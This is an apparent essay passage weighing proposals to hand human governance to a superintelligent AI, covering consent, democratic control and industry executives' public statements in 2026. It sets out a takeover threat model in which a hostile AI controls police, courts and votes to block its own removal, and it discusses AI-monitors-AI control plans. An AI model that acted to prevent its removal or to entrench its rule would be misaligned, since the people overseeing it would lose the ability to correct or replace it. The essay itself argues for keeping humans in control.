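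A legal time limit doesn't make a delegation of power revocable if the ruler controls the people who enforce the limit. In March 1933 the German parliament gave Hitler's cabinet the power to make laws without parliament's approval for four years. By the time the act was due to expire, parliament contained only Hitler's supporters, and they renewed it. An AI whose mandate expired every five years could also rule permanently if it ran the police and the courts and counted the votes on whether to remove it.

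Under a revocable arrangement, citizens can notice and replace an AI that has serious faults but isn't hostile, such as one that manages hospitals badly or misunderstands what people want. Such arrangements work worst against a hostile and highly capable AI, because it would have both the motive and the ability to prevent its removal. A trial period is therefore worth having, but it isn't a substitute for good evidence of alignment.

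Alexander's own argument seems to favour lending. If the state is a service provider, citizens should be able to dismiss it for bad service. A defender of the godlike AI could reply that a perfectly aligned provider would never give them a reason to, so the right to dismiss it would be useless or even dangerous, since people might use it by mistake. That is true of a perfect provider, but people can't be certain they have one, and what people want changes. Their great-grandchildren may want a kind of life nobody considered when the AI took power.

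### Consent and human agency

Teslo's main objection is about consent. Under a godlike AI, she argues, people would live comfortably but no longer choose the direction of their civilisation. She finds it hard to see what democracy would mean there, or how most of humanity would get to agree to the arrangement. She also thinks its supporters have no satisfying explanation of how people could remain useful to one another, and that the promised utopia looks more like a dystopia.

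A referendum could meet part of her objection, but it would have to be worldwide, because the AI would rule everyone and a vote in California or even the whole United States couldn't commit Nigeria or Japan. Even then, people can consent freely only if they can safely refuse. The employee Teslo met accepted AI rule largely because he feared extinction, and the work of companies like his employer creates that danger. If companies first make refusal deadly, a vote to accept won't show that people want AI to rule them.

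Zhou is more concerned with what people do with their lives. He describes a friend who prompted Claude for a couple of days and set a world record for a computer-assisted speedrun of *Pokémon Blue*, a game he had never run. Zhou reacted to this as he had to Alexander's essay, by feeling that he didn't want it. He thinks the only future worth building is one in which people can perfect themselves, not one in which a machine solves all their problems. This resembles Donahue's objection that a people needs the chance to achieve things together, but Zhou applies it to individuals as well.

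Zhou hopes that a machine given control might remember what people had written and hand control back, but people would then govern themselves only with the machine's permission. He says no one, human or artificial, should have the power to give or refuse that permission, and he states for the record that he does not consent.

### Whether humans could stay in control

Several people at AI companies say humans should stay in charge. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) reports that Meta's Alexandr Wang has warned against a "handover" of society and that OpenAI's Sam Altman has warned against a loss of "agency and control". Mowshowitz reports that the alignment researcher Jan Leike rejects the claim that handover is the industry's "silent consensus".

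These statements are easy to agree with because they leave open which humans should be in control. Humans would still be in charge even if fewer than 25 people controlled the future, which is what nonplus fears. A democrat should want to know how citizens would control the companies and governments that control the AI.

In Mowshowitz's summary, OpenAI's Boaz Barak would use AI systems to monitor other AI systems, and keep the aligned ones far enough ahead that misaligned ones could never endanger the world. The plan would require a limit on how fast AI improves, and Barak doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one. Parekh imagines billions of AIs working for eight billion people instead of one AI in charge. That would spread power more widely, but people who gave their AIs more freedom might still outcompete those who checked every decision.

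Mowshowitz thinks all such plans would either collapse or lead to something worse than handover. The only exception he knows of is not building superintelligence. He says most AI companies and their leaders know that people don't want a handover, but they have no better plan, so they talk vaguely about democracy and hope to work something out later with the help of wiser AIs.

This is a serious challenge, and nobody he discusses has met it. But there might be a stable arrangement that nobody has described yet. In the eighteenth century many educated people agreed with Montesquieu that a republic could survive only in a small territory. The Americans then built a large one, although their first constitution worked so badly that they replaced it within a decade. People who tried to control a superintelligence might not get a second attempt, so they have much more reason to want a good plan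 at the start.

Even if Mowshowitz is right, his argument supports not building superintelligence at least as strongly as it supports handing over power. A ban on building it would face the same competitive pressure as human control, since any country that broke the ban might gain an enormous advantage. But a ban may be easier to enforce than human control, because inspectors can find a giant data centre more easily than they can tell whether a general made a decision or only approved an AI's choice. A meritocrat can also accept a ban, because the claim that the ablest should rule doesn't oblige anyone to create a more able candidate.

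### Axios and Amodei

On 25 November 2026, the news site Axios reported that executives at rival companies were objecting to an idea it described as widely held at Anthropic, namely that people ought to let a superintelligent AI make some of their decisions for them (Mills, 2026, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*). Critics told Axios that this would put people on a slippery slope to giving up free will.

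Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, denied it the same day. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes him as saying that he does not believe people should "surrender human free will" to AI, and that "it's absurd to suggest that I do". He said AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. Mills's follow-up, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (2026), reports that he accused rival AI leaders of "vibes-based" positioning. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, agreed with Amodei.

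Amodei opposes letting AI govern but has a mixed view of letting it do particular tasks by itself. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026) reports that he thinks more freedom for AI is often clearly desirable, and will save many lives, in tasks such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug and writing software from start to finish.

The distinction is sound, but it is hard to maintain when an AI helps build its successor. The Straits Times reports that Claude was already writing more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September and speeding up the development of the next model. An AI doing this work is only writing software, but it may also be shaping the system that later runs the economy or advises the president. Amodei seems to see the problem, since he said it may make sense to limit AI's ability to develop more powerful systems by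 itself.

Some people doubted Amodei's denial. The Straits Times noted that he hadn't addressed his earlier remarks on the subject. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (2026), Connor Williams argues that it is reasonable to infer Amodei's support for handover from his writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Parekh names one of those leaders, the co-founder Tom Brown, who said in 2025 that he expected a "handoff". Amodei also had a commercial reason to reassure people, because Anthropic had gone public the week before.

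Mowshowitz, who does not defend the companies' plans, found that the denial matched Amodei's other public statements. The closest he found to contrary evidence was a 2023 Anthropic slide, which Zhou quotes as envisioning a "utopia ruled by God in a box". Mowshowitz doubts that the slide went through full corporate approval, and Amodei was not the speaker.

Axios and Amodei could both be right, since many Anthropic employees may favour giving AI some decision-making power while their chief executive opposes letting it govern. Talk of "free will" made the two positions sound more opposed than they were. As Mowshowitz points out, people already give AI some decision-making power whenever they let it write a program. In his denial, Amodei says what he wants but doesn't explain how Anthropic would keep a superintelligence under democratic control.

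Executives have good reason to avoid association with handover. Williams calls it extremely unpopular with the general public, and Castro cites recent polling showing substantial concern about AI and its data centres, though people can worry about AI without having an opinion on being governed by it. IE University's 2021 survey on replacing politicians with AI is now mainly of historical interest, because respondents answered more than a year before ChatGPT came out and because giving some politicians' jobs to AI is a much smaller step than giving up control permanently.
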